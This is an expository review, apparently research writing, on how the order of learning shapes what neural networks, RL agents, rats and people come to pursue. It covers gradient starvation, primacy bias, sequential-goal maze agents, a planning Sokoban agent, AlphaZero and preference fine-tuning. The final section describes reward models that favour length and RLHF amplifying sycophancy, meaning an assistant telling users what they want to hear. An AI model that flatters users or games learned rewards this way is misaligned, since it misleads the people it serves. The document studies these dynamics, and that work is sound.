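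Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let *s*ᵢ be the strength of feature *i*, and *z*ⱼ* the network's response to feature *j* at the end of training. Feature *i* starves feature *j* if

d*z*ⱼ* / d(*s*ᵢ²) < 0,

which means that strengthening *i* in the data leaves the network with a weaker final response to *j*. They proved that the stronger of two features starves the weaker one when the two overlap slightly across the examples. The proof assumes a very wide network that behaves linearly and a penalty on large weights. It compares finished networks, and *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) points out that it does not explicitly show the gradients shrinking as training goes on.

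Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. A network can learn chess or learn to follow the arrows, and once it follows the arrows, it stops making the errors it would need to learn chess.

They tested a remedy on coloured digits, in a task like the one Li and colleagues used. A quarter of the labels were wrong, so a network using only the digits' shape could score at most 75%. Colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% of the time in the test. An ordinary network scored 23.7% on the test. A network trained with a penalty on large outputs, instead of the usual penalty on large weights, scored 68.4%. The researchers used the test conditions to tune the penalty, which inflates that figure.

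The penalised network retained the misleading colour cue it had learned early. When Pezeshki and colleagues removed the digits and left only the colour, both networks followed the cue and scored 9.4%. But the penalised network was much less confident about colour, so the digit's shape could outweigh it when both were present.

The severity of starvation depends on which errors the early cue leaves. In the low-hanging-fruit experiment, the network that learned both digits and patterns kept improving because the two cues could fail on different images. In the platform game with coins on ledges, a few remaining coins were enough to reverse the habit of moving right, though only after hundreds of updates.

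A model can also learn a feature late without earlier learning having held it back. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) argues that syntax masks meaning in language models, because the loss curves much more steeply in the directions that encode syntax and these dominate each update. But in the approximation it uses, with a fixed learning rate, the error in each direction shrinks at a rate that doesn't depend on the others, so the model would learn meaning just as slowly if it already knew all the syntax.

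There is also evidence against persistence. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (2025) sorted a network's neurons by whether they responded more to the correct class or to a misleading feature. At a high learning rate, almost all the neurons that responded more to the class after about ten updates still did at the end of training, but many of those that responded more to the misleading feature did not. On coloured digits, a large update could abruptly reduce a neuron's growing reliance on colour, presumably because the network had just misclassified examples in which the colour was misleading.

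### The primacy bias

Many reinforcement-learning agents store past experience in a replay buffer and train on it repeatedly. Early experience stays in the buffer longest, so agents train on it most. *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2022) defines the primacy bias as a tendency to overfit initial experiences that harms later learning.

In one experiment, early training did lasting damage to an agent that had to make a simulated four-legged robot run. After the agent had collected 100 data points, the researchers updated it 100,000 times on those points alone, then let it train normally. It had still not recovered after almost a million further steps of experience. No practical system trains like this, but an agent that made nine updates per step, instead of the usual one, also did badly.

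The failing agent had collected good enough experience to learn from, but its network could no longer do so. Nikishin and colleagues showed this by giving the agent's replay buffer to a fresh network, which learned quickly and came close to the best possible performance. This ruled out poor experience as the cause, which had been plausible because an agent that can't run never discovers the rewards for running.

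To address this, they reset part or all of the network at intervals and kept the buffer. Across 26 Atari games, this raised the average score over the middle half of results from 0.38 to 0.48. For agents controlling simulated bodies with 32 updates per step, resets more than doubled performance. They made no difference on tasks the agent already learned reliably. Resets also don't always work. In a small experiment, *A Forget-and-Grow Strategy for Deep Reinforcement Learning Scaling in Continuous Control* (2025) found that an agent still overfitted its early data after seven resets.

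This is weaker support for the heuristics-first argument than it may seem. The over-trained agent ran badly and had no useful early habit to fall back on. According to the survey *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024), researchers have moved from early overfitting to measurable faults as the explanation, such as neurons that stop responding, weights that grow too large, and features that collapse into a few independent directions. Such faults would hinder learning a new heuristic as much as learning a new goal.

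Network size also affects whether early learning persists. Harwani and Zheng (2026), in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*, trained pairs of small image classifiers that differed only in their first phase of training. One network started on the target task and the other on images with random labels. Both then trained mainly on the target task until their performance settled. Among narrow networks, those started on random labels ended up clearly worse, but among wide networks the gap almost disappeared.

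By the end, networks of every size did badly on the random labels from the first phase, yet having learned those labels still hindered the narrow networks. Harwani and Zheng found that narrow networks reused more of the same neurons for both tasks, which may be why. Random labels are an extreme case, though, because nothing a network learns from them helps later, whereas a robot that has put red balls in a box has at least learned to grip.

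They found a similar effect in language models with 100 million to one billion parameters. Models that spent the first half of training on code, mathematics, German or Finnish, and the second half mostly on English, ended up worse at English than models that started on English. The models that started on English also saw about twice as much of it. This may explain part of the gap, although the researchers judged that training had largely converged by the end of each half.

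Starting from a pretrained model can slow later learning too. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) studied reinforcement learning in which a program checks whether a language model's answer is correct. Models trained on a mixture of easy and hard problems improved mostly on those they could already solve. In a smaller experiment, a network first learned digits from data in which some digits were rare, then trained on rewards for correct answers. The more uneven the first data set, the longer the network took to master the rare digits. But long training on hard examples made it forget the common ones, so its early learning was not permanent.

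### Training agents on two goals in turn

These experiments measure how well a network performs, whereas *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) measured what agents pursue. The agents moved through randomly generated eight-by-eight mazes, each containing an object of a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. Reaching the object gave a reward of 1 and ended the episode, and every other move gave a reward of −0.1.

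The objects came in 12 combinations of colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, diamond, plus or ring). The researchers trained one agent on each combination for three million steps. They then made eight copies of each agent and trained each copy on a different red or black object for another three million steps. They left out blue in the second stage because red and blue each occupy one colour channel of the image, so results for blue would mirror those for red. This gave 12 one-stage and 96 two-stage agents, or 108 for the main analysis. Another 190 agents trained with a second, worthless object in some mazes, which brought the total to 298.

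To test an agent, Brown and Young put it in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, if either. Adding green and two new shapes gave 24 objects and therefore 276 pairs, with 100 episodes for each pair. Then they tried to summarise each agent's choices with one score per object, so that

P(A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B),

where σ is the logistic function. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and predicted the rest. Leaving out near-ties, the scores identified the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs.

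The agents' preferences were therefore fairly consistent, although they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training. This consistency doesn't show that they compared outcomes, because a learned attraction to crosses and a weaker one to red would also produce consistent scores. The agent that Mini and colleagues studied had a similar attraction to cheese.

Shape generally had more influence than colour. Crosses were the strongest feature, and black, the colour of the walls, was the weakest. Langosco and colleagues had found that colour had more influence than shape when the objects were gems and lines, so the easier feature to learn depends on how the objects are drawn.

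Agents kept the values they learned in the first stage. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still went for blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. To check that this was general, Brown and Young compared agents whose first object had a given feature with agents trained identically except that their first object had a different feature in its place. The first group valued the given feature much more, even though it was absent from the second stage.

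When both training stages shared a feature, the agent's preference for it grew stronger and inhibited preferences for new features. After training on a red diamond and then a red cross, an agent valued red more than before, but it valued crosses far less than an agent trained only on red crosses. We would expect this from gradient starvation, since an agent that already heads for red things reaches red crosses from the start and has few failures to learn from. The training curves fit this explanation. Reward often dropped when the object changed, but in some cases it hardly fell, because the new object had a feature the agent already pursued.

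The order of the two objects therefore mattered when they shared a feature. Agents often valued crosses much less if the cross came second. The researchers saw no strong effect of order when the objects shared no feature.

### The latent policy gradient model

Brown and Young also built a small model to predict an agent's preferences from its training history alone. It replaces the network's 4.8 million parameters with ten numbers, *w*, which start out equal. An object's features are a list of ones and zeros, φ, and its value is

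v = φ · S*w*.

The matrix *S* sets how strongly each feature drives learning, and allows for confusion, where training on one feature changes the value of another. Given one object, the model predicts that the agent will reach it with probability *p* = σ(*v*). Each stage of training adjusts *w* by gradient ascent to increase

J = p + τh(p),

where *h*(*p*) is the entropy of the choice, which is highest when *p* is 0.5. The constant τ stops the model from becoming completely certain. The gradient of *J* is

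(1 − τv) σ(v)(1 − σ(v)) Sᵀφ,

so *w* always moves in the direction *S*ᵀφ, and stops when the object's value reaches 1/τ. If training continues until then, the result is

w_new = w_old + [(1/τ − φ · S w_old) / ‖Sᵀφ‖²] Sᵀφ.

The numerator is the gap between the object's target value and its current value. The rest of the formula divides the gap among the object's features. Geometrically, this is a projection, since training moves *w* from its old setting to the nearest one that gives the new object its target value.

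Suppose there are three features, red, cross and ring, with no confusion, equal strengths, starting values of zero and a target value of 4. A red cross, (1, 1, 0), starts with a value of 0, so the gap is 4. Splitting the gap equally between red and cross gives feature values of (2, 2, 0). If the agent then trains on a red ring, (1, 0, 1), that object already has a value of 2 because it is red. The remaining gap is only 2, so red and ring gain 1 each, giving (3, 2, 1).

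| Training | Red | Cross | Ring | Value of red cross | Value of red ring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross, then red ring | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Red ring alone | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

The agent that trained on the red ring last still prefers the red cross. Offered a cross and a ring in a new colour, it would choose the cross 73% of the time, while the agent with the opposite history would choose the cross 27% of the time. The ring's value rises by 1 instead of 2 because red already supplies half of the target.

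With a blue cross and a red ring, by contrast, neither object gives the other any initial value. All four features finish at 2 in either order, which fits the absence of strong order effects. The cross feature also keeps its value when the agent trains only on rings, because the model changes only the current object's features. This version of the model therefore assumes persistence, and the same assumption applies to agents trained for only two stages.

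The formula also implies that going back to the first object would weaken the effect of order. Another round on the red cross would change (3, 2, 1) to (2.5, 1.5, 1). If the two objects kept alternating, the values would approach (2.67, 1.33, 1.33), whichever object came first. A robot that visits nurseries and kitchens on alternate days might therefore be affected much less by the order than one that finishes with nurseries before it sees a kitchen.

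The target of 4 makes the arithmetic easy but exaggerates the effect. When Brown and Young fitted the model to all their agents, τ was 0.698, which gives a target of about 1.43. With that target and the same other simplifications, the agent in the first row would choose the cross only 59% of the time. The fitted model also starts slightly below zero and gives crosses almost twice the strength of red.

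### How much the order mattered

Brown and Young compared their model with one that ignored the order of the stages and one that used only the last stage. Their error measure is zero for perfect predictions, and guessing that all outcomes are equally likely scored 0.3679.

| Model | Error when fitted to all agents | Error on two-stage agents when fitted only to one-stage agents |
|---|---|---|
| Full model | 0.1513 | 0.1851 |
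| Ignores order | 0.1534 | 0.2018 |
| Uses only the last stage | 0.2041 | 0.2644 |

Accounting for the first stage reduced the error by 0.0507, and adding the order reduced it by only another 0.0021, so knowing what an agent had trained on was much more useful than knowing which object came first. This is good evidence that early values persist, but weak evidence that order has a large effect overall.

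The average may understate the effect where it occurs. Of the 96 two-stage agents in the main analysis, 48 trained on objects with no feature in common and eight trained on the same object twice, so order could clearly matter for only the other 40. When the researchers fitted the models to one-stage agents and tested them on two-stage ones, ignoring order worsened predictions by a larger margin. Brown and Young also suspect that their model doesn't fully capture the effect of order.

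Each agent had a single random seed, and Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that agents with identical training could rely on different colour channels. This matters less for the main findings, which are averages over many agents with parallel combinations of colour and shape. But all the agents used one network architecture and one training algorithm, in one kind of maze, so the findings don't show whether another design would behave the same way. Nobody has tested longer sequences of goals in this set-up.

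These agents learned one simple goal after another, rather than heuristics followed by a broad objective. A red cross and a red ring are equally narrow targets, and an agent that can find one already has most of the skill it needs to find the other. The experimenters also decided when the first goal stopped earning reward. In the tidying robot's training, boxing red things and making rooms tidy would both earn reward from the first session, and the robot would have to learn to predict the results of its actions before it could pursue tidiness. The model can't represent that step because it treats every goal as a sum of visible features. Starvation by the red-object habit might slow the step down, but experiments with two equally simple goals can't test this.

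## Whether planning comes before or after habit

Rats appear to plan before they form habits, which is the opposite of the order we would expect if they learned the simplest strategy first. A hungry rat moderately trained to press a lever for food presses less once experimenters have devalued the food. After much longer training, it keeps pressing for food it no longer wants. Adams reported this effect of overtraining in 1982, and many later studies of rats have found it too. Researchers usually interpret it to mean that the rat first presses the lever to get the food and later does so out of habit.

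The effect has limits, and *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) tries to explain several of them. If a rat can perform two actions that bring different foods, the actions stay sensitive to devaluation even after extensive training. Weaker evidence suggests the same for actions close to the reward, such as entering the compartment where the food arrives. Overtrained rats also still respond to devaluation if they have lesions in the dorsolateral striatum, while rats with lesions in parts of the prefrontal cortex ignore it even after moderate training.

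The prefrontal lesion results suggest that a healthy rat has already formed a habit while it is still acting for the food. If so, rats may learn habitual and goal-directed behavior at about the same time, with further training changing only which one controls lever pressing. *Hierarchical Action Control*, a 2019 review, suggests that a rat with a lesion may instead ignore devaluation because it can't retrieve or act on what it learned about the food, not because a habit has taken over. The review adds that overtrained rats ignore devaluation only in tests where the experimenters withhold the food, and treats this as a sign that goal-directed control can suppress habits.

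### Why planning could win early

In the model that Daw and colleagues propose, the brain has two ways of estimating how much reward an action will bring. Tree search links predictions about what each action does: pressing the lever delivers food, and entering the compartment lets the rat eat it. Caching stores a single number for each action, with no record of what the action leads to. Tree search responds to devaluation immediately because the food is part of the calculation, but a cached number stays the same until the rat has new experience of the action.

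Caching needs more experience than tree search because value has to pass back from each action to the one before. Suppose food is worth 1 and each trial moves a stored value a tenth of the way towards its target. After the first rewarded trial, entering the compartment has a value of 0.1, but pressing the lever still has a value of 0, because entering had a value of 0 when the rat pressed. After ten trials, entering has a value of 0.65 and pressing has a value of 0.26. A rat that uses tree search can work out after one rewarded trial that pressing is worthwhile, though it will be unsure whether the lever always works.

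Tree search takes more computation. In a realistic task an animal can't explore every branch, so it must take shortcuts, and Daw and colleagues treat the resulting errors as noise that builds up with each step of the search. The rat then uses whichever estimate is less uncertain. In the invented figures below, each step of search adds 0.005 to the uncertainty. Evaluating the lever takes two steps, and evaluating the compartment takes one.

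| Action and stage of training | Tree search: limited data | Tree search: noise | Tree search: total | Cache | In control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, early | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0.040 | Tree search |
| Lever, late | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.008 | Cache |
| Compartment, late | 0.002 | 0.005 | 0.007 | 0.008 | Tree search |

Both systems' estimates always remain uncertain, because the model gives less weight to old experience to allow for changes in the task. With two actions and two foods, the rat has less recent experience of each. Tree search makes better use of that limited experience, so it controls the rat's behavior for longer.

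The model accounts for both the overtraining effect and its exceptions, but Daw and colleagues assumed the search noise rather than measuring it, and they aimed to interpret the pattern rather than fit the numbers closely. They also gave their simulated rat a working tree search from the start, so it has to learn what the lever does but not how to plan. A network with random initial weights has to learn both, so early planning in rats does not contradict the claim that such a network would learn heuristics first.

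### Cheap to learn, cheap to run, economical with data

The rat experiments bring together three properties that the word "cheap" can hide.

| Property | What it measures | What it tends to favour |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap to learn | The training a network needs, from its present state, to acquire the disposition | Heuristics, if the network can't yet plan |
| Cheap to run | The time or computation that each decision takes | Heuristics |
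| Economical with data | The experience of a new task that the agent needs before it acts well | Planning |

A tidying robot that can already plan might need only one session in a greenhouse to learn where the storage box is. But it might take several seconds to choose each movement, and training it to plan might have taken millions of updates. In this respect, a rat is more like a pretrained network than a newly initialised one, because it already has much of the machinery for planning when it first encounters the lever.

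The computation needed for planning may also matter less for an artificial agent. Many networks do the same amount of arithmetic for every decision, whether or not they use it to plan. Training does not directly favour replacing a plan that works with a habit in such a network, unless it rewards speed or penalises computation.

### Overtraining in people

If habits take over because they require little computation, long practice should make people habitual too. In 2009, Tricomi and colleagues reported that it did. Their 31 participants pressed keys to earn two kinds of snack, for either one day or three, and then ate as much as they wanted of one kind. This made that snack less valuable to them, but the three-day group reduced its key presses for it less than the one-day group did.

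De Wit, Kindt and colleagues (2018), in *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits*, found no effect of overtraining in five experiments. In one, 74 students pressed foot pedals to avoid electric shocks to their wrists, after either two or 33 practice trials with each signal. The researchers then disconnected the electrodes on one wrist, so the pedal for that side no longer had a purpose. Students with more practice were no more likely to keep pressing it.

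Another of the experiments followed Tricomi and colleagues' procedure and found that people with more than five times as much practice were just as sensitive to devaluation. During training, the one-day group pressed 2,105 times on average and the three-day group 11,407 times. After eating their fill of one snack, the one-day group pressed for it 1.1 times per second less than before and for the other snack 0.31 times per second more, a difference of 1.41. In the three-day group, the rates fell by 1.65 and 0.26, a difference of 1.39.

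People in these experiments still made some responses for outcomes they no longer wanted, so the failures don't show that they had no habits. De Wit and colleagues suggest that healthy people may easily override a habit, or that three days is too short to form one. In one diary study, people took 66 days on average to form an everyday habit. Most of the tasks also let people choose between responses, and such a choice keeps rats goal-directed.

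Researchers have since proposed two explanations with opposite implications for learning order. Pool and colleagues and Gera and colleagues, who also found no effect of overtraining, suggested that minimal training had already made most participants as habitual as they would become, which would mean that habits form almost immediately. *The evaluation of devaluation* (2026) describes a preregistered experiment that used money instead of snacks and again found no effect. It attributes the apparent habits in earlier work to faulty devaluation, since experimenters can't make people eat until they no longer want a snack, and participants may misunderstand the task. If so, people who seemed habitual were acting for an outcome all along. The snack experiment by de Wit and colleagues is hard to reconcile with fully formed habits, because both groups clearly pressed less for the snack they had eaten.

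Longer training has also produced habits in other tasks. *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans* (2023) reports that habits became stronger with longer training in a mobile game. But the more engaged players, who trained more and earned more rewards, were more likely to remain goal-directed. In *Naturally disengaging control to reveal habits* (2025), overtraining produced habits in a maze task with several stages and in a version with only the final stage. Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues (2025), in *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans*, used a test in which responding prevents a reward instead of earning it, and found no such effect. The amount of practice is evidently a poor guide to whether a person will act out of habit.

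These experiments also raise doubts about equating habits with caching. In the mobile game study's exploratory analysis, players who relied more on a caching-like form of learning were more goal-directed, not less. De Wit and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which that form of learning was unrelated to performance on a devaluation test. If human habits don't come from cached values, Daw and colleagues' model may correctly explain why planning works well early but not why habits appear later.

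### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

An artificial agent can start without any ability to plan, and researchers can examine its internals as it learns. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* with an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull a box, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable.

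Unlike PlaNet, the agent has no separate component for predicting the results of its actions. Its network uses a design called DRC, with three layers that each have a memory laid out like the board. The network updates these memories three times before every move. Bush and colleagues count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

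They first trained probes to predict, from the network's activations, the direction from which the agent would next step onto each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Either answer could also be "never". They scored the probes by F1, a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 for perfect predictions. In one breakdown by direction, the probes scored between 0.72 and 0.84, while a probe given only the same square of the raw board scored at most 0.23.

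The probes' predictions, drawn on the board, formed connected routes from boxes to targets. As the network updated its memories, several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Sometimes the network began with an obvious route that was blocked and replaced it with a longer one. When the researchers made the agent stand still for its first five moves, which gave it 15 extra updates, the routes became better predictions of its later moves.

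To test whether the agent used these routes, Bush and colleagues edited its activations in 200 levels where it could walk to the boxes by a short or a long route, and in another 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. They added the probe's pattern for "never" to squares on the short route, and a pattern for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. They counted an edit as successful if the agent then solved the level by the longer route.

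| Layer edited | Agent walks the long way | Same, with random patterns | Box goes the long way | Same, with random patterns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random patterns sometimes worked too, so part of the effect may come from disturbing the network. The difference is still large, and the decoded plan changed along with the agent's behaviour.

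*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the mechanism in the same type of network. Many of the channels directly represent a tendency to move in a particular direction, either soon or much later. The paper traces how convolutional kernels, small sets of weights that combine information from neighbouring squares, build these tendencies into a plan. It also cites an earlier finding that the network solved 4.7% more levels when it could process the first observation ten times before moving, so on most levels the extra thinking didn't change whether the agent succeeded.

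The agent could still act short-sightedly after training. Bush and colleagues built 200 levels in which a box stands next to a target at the entrance to a corridor, with another box and target at the far end. Pushing the first box onto its target blocks the corridor and makes the level unsolvable. The agent solved none of these levels when it had to move immediately, but most of them when it had time to think. Editing its plan could also produce the right behaviour without the extra time. This resembles the competition in rats, in that a quick response controls behaviour before a better plan is ready. However, the agent's quick response could come from an unfinished plan rather than a separate heuristic.

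To find out when planning appeared, the researchers saved a checkpoint every million moves for the first 50 million of the agent's 250 million training moves. At each checkpoint, they trained new probes and counted how many of 1,000 medium-difficulty levels the agent could solve with five moves of thinking time but not without it. The agent's representations of its future moves and pushes mostly appeared early. Over the same period, the agent became able to improve its plans while standing still and began to solve more levels when given time to think.

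Planning could appear early in training and still come after heuristics. If an episode lasted 100 moves, there would be 10,000 episodes between checkpoints, enough for crude habits to form and disappear without being observed. The probes also predict the agent's own future behaviour, so their scores could rise partly because that behaviour becomes more consistent. The corridor levels would provide a better test. At each checkpoint, researchers could count how often the agent blocks the corridor with and without thinking time, to see whether the short-sighted response came first.

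Sokoban may also be unusually favourable to planning. Crude responses probably earn less reward in a game where one wrong push can ruin a level than on the open grid where Elliott and colleagues' agent moved towards the cheese. The network also repeatedly updates a memory laid out like the board, which suits a procedure that extends routes one square at a time. Bush and colleagues found some evidence of planning in a more standard image network that played Sokoban and in a DRC agent that played a version of Pac-Man, but it is still unknown whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

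### What AlphaZero's network learned first

AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing itself, could search from the start because its developers built the search in. A neural network suggests moves and estimates who will win. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search then explores 800 simulated continuations before selecting each move in training. The network learns to predict both the moves the search selects and the result of the game. In this respect, the planner comes first, and the network gradually learns to give the planner's answers without searching.

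In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) examined checkpoints from a million steps of training. At each checkpoint, they measured how well a set of human concepts predicted the network's estimate of who would win. Material, roughly the value of the pieces each side has left, began to matter at about 16,000 steps. King safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move) began to matter from about 32,000 steps. The network adopted standard opening moves between 25,000 and 60,000 steps. For example, four common replies to White advancing the king's pawn together rose from 20% to 80% of the network's preference.

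Material in chess fits well with the idea that networks learn the easiest useful cues first. A network can read piece counts almost directly from its input, and the side with more pieces usually wins. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion, came to a similar view by looking at games between checkpoints, without seeing the measurements. He thought the network understood material only crudely at 16,000 steps and solidly at 32,000, and that later gains came largely from judging king safety and knowing which attacks would succeed.

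Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics, which bring quick gains, before positional play, whose benefits take many moves to appear. To test this, the researchers played checkpoints against each other from ten tactical openings and ten quieter, positional ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 steps, AlphaZero's Elo rating, a measure of chess strength, rose by an estimated 365 points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Over the next 64,000 steps, it rose by 152 and 123. Both differences fit Kramnik's view, but they are small.

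McGrath and colleagues attribute the delay in positional skill to search's dependence on what the network has learned. An untrained network gives all 20 possible first moves about equal weight, while a trained one weights them roughly as if there were only seven or eight. A search that divided 800 continuations evenly among 20 moves at every turn could cover every line to a depth of only about 2.2 moves, compared with about 3.4 if it considered seven moves at every turn. An agent that plans from the beginning may therefore still need heuristics for discarding bad moves before it can plan far ahead.

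The network also appears to have learned to look at least one move ahead without the search. Probes could tell from its activations whether the opponent was threatening checkmate, and were more accurate in later layers. *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance* (2022) found a related order in a version of AlphaZero that learned the board game Hex. With search, the program began to pass tests of whether it could use a concept before the network could alone. The network also represented short-term concepts slightly better than long-term ones.

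Much of the chess timeline was the same in a second training run, but some preferences depended on chance. In one well-known position, two of four networks gave about 90% of their preference to one reply, and the other two gave over 85% to another. The probes don't show whether the network uses a concept. The researchers also chose which concepts to look for. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) reports that AlphaZero's games contain features absent from human games, so a timeline built from human concepts may omit some of what the network learned early.

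### Whether planning within one game is a broad objective

The Sokoban agent is good evidence that reinforcement learning can produce outcome-directed behaviour without a built-in planner. The agent sometimes formed sensible plans when the researchers added boxes or made walls appear and disappear, so its planning was not limited to familiar layouts. But it always planned to get boxes onto targets. The experiments do not show that it could use the same planning ability to pursue a different outcome, so they are not evidence of a broad objective.

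AlphaZero's aim is just as narrow, and its developers supplied that aim by building a search for winning moves. A rat's desire for food is much broader, since it affects what the rat does almost everywhere, but the rat had that desire before it saw a lever. In the experiment, it learned a way to get food in one chamber.

Researchers could test how broad an agent's goals are by training it on several Sokoban-like games with the same grid and moves but different rewarded outcomes, such as getting boxes onto targets or clearing a path to a door. At each checkpoint, they would describe a new outcome in a form the agent already understood and check whether it planned towards that outcome. An agent that planned well for every familiar outcome but not for a new one would have several narrow goals. A tidying robot could develop in the same way, planning separately for clear worktops in kitchens and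 clear desks in offices. Planning might then replace its heuristics quite early in training, while a single objective covering all twenty kinds of room formed much later or never.

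## Surface habits learned early in preference fine-tuning

The agents in mazes and Sokoban levels earned reward for one outcome in one kind of environment. A language model trained as an assistant answers questions on many subjects, and much of its reward comes from judgements about which answers are better. This training could teach it broad traits from the start, so assistants are a useful test of the idea that dispositions begin narrow.

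Developers usually train an assistant in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers to instructions. In preference fine-tuning, it learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one of which a person or another model has marked as better.

### Two ways to learn from preferences

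One way is to train a reward model, a network that gives each answer a score. For a prompt *x*, a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l, its loss is

L_R = −log σ( r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) ),

where *r* is the score and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises above the rejected one's. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model's policy, π, to increase

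E[ r(x, y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ].

Here π_ref is the model before this stage. The second term penalises the new model for moving away from it, and β sets the size of the penalty.

The other way, direct preference optimisation (DPO), needs no separate reward model. It trains the language model on the pairs with the loss

L_DPO = −log σ( β [ log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ] ).

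This makes the preferred answer more likely, relative to the rejected one, than it was under the starting model. Im and Li (2024) note in *Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* that both methods have the same best policy under mild assumptions.

In both losses, as with cross-entropy, a pair's influence on the update is proportional to 1 − *p*, where *p* is now the probability the model gives to the recorded preference. DPO starts with *p* at 0.5 for every pair, because π and π_ref are identical, and a new reward model starts close to that. The first update therefore weights all pairs about equally and follows the average difference between preferred and rejected answers. If preferred answers are usually longer, most pairs push the model toward favoring length, whatever their topic. The details that make an answer about tax law correct have little in common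 with those that make a proof correct, so pairs on different topics reinforce correctness together only if the network already represents it in a general way.

### Length against correctness

Suppose that in each pair of answers, one is longer and only one is correct. Raters prefer the longer answer in 70% of pairs and the correct answer in 60%, and longer preferred answers are no more likely to be correct than shorter preferred answers. A simple reward model gives *L* more reward to the longer answer and *C* more to the correct one. Both values start at zero.

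If the network can use both features equally easily, the first update raises *L* twice as much as *C*. If it represents length three times as strongly, *L* grows 18 times as fast at first. Availability contributes a factor of nine because it counts twice: the weight for a stronger feature gets larger updates, and each change in that weight has more effect on the reward. With a learning rate of 0.1, ten updates give these results:

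| | *L* | *C* | Probability given to a long wrong answer over a short correct one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal availability | 0.18 | 0.09 | 52% |
| Length three times as available | 0.75 | 0.08 | 66% |
| Correctness three times as available | 0.18 | 0.36 | 45% |
| Any of these, after full training | 0.85 | 0.41 | 61% |

When length is easier to use than correctness, the reward model relies on length more heavily after ten updates than at the end of training. When correctness is easier to use, the model at first prefers short correct answers, then switches to long wrong ones after about 27 updates. The surface trait therefore comes first here only if it is easy enough to use.

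Full training does not remove the preference for length, because the labels contain it. The final values are ln(0.7/0.3) and ln(0.6/0.4), which best fit the raters' choices. An early habit of this kind may persist because it continues to fit the training data.

Optimising a language model against this reward can then exaggerate the preference for long answers. The best policy under the penalty multiplies the original odds of a long answer by e^(L/β). If the model originally gave long answers half the time and correct answers half the time, a β of 0.5 raises the share of long answers to 84% and the share of correct answers to 69%. A β of 0.2 raises them to 99% and 88%, so the model is more accurate but almost always gives long answers.

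*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a more general account of such amplification for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. According to *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), whether the model becomes more or less sycophantic depends on how agreement with the user correlates with the learned reward in the original model's answers. To a first approximation, the model becomes more agreeable if its agreeable answers earn a higher average reward than its other answers.

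*Selective Tie Learning* (2026) describes how Moya and colleagues traced DPO's reliance on surface features to two sources. A surface feature may be more common in preferred answers, or it may be correlated with the features that make an answer good. They found that training on ties, pairs of equally good answers, suppresses this reliance. In the example, adding an equal number of ties that differ in length and are labeled by coin toss would reduce the final *L* from 0.85 to 0.40, but *C* only from 0.41 to 0.39.

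### How much of the gain was length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how much reinforcement learning from human feedback depended on response length. The researchers trained Llama-7B models on three preference sets: questions and answers rated by people (WebGPT), technical answers ranked by votes (Stack), and conversations with automatically generated preferences (RLCD).

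| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in which the longer answer was preferred | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Correlation between length and reward, for answers to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Average tokens per answer, before and after reinforcement learning | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not explained by length | 2% | 53.4% | 27.2% |

The last row comes from comparing answers of similar length from before and after training. On WebGPT, the reward for answers of a given length hardly changed, so nearly all the improvement in reward came from writing longer answers.

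The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly, yet length and reward were strongly correlated. Even a small weight on length can produce such a correlation if the reward model has learned little else, and the WebGPT reward model predicted people's choices only 61.5% of the time.

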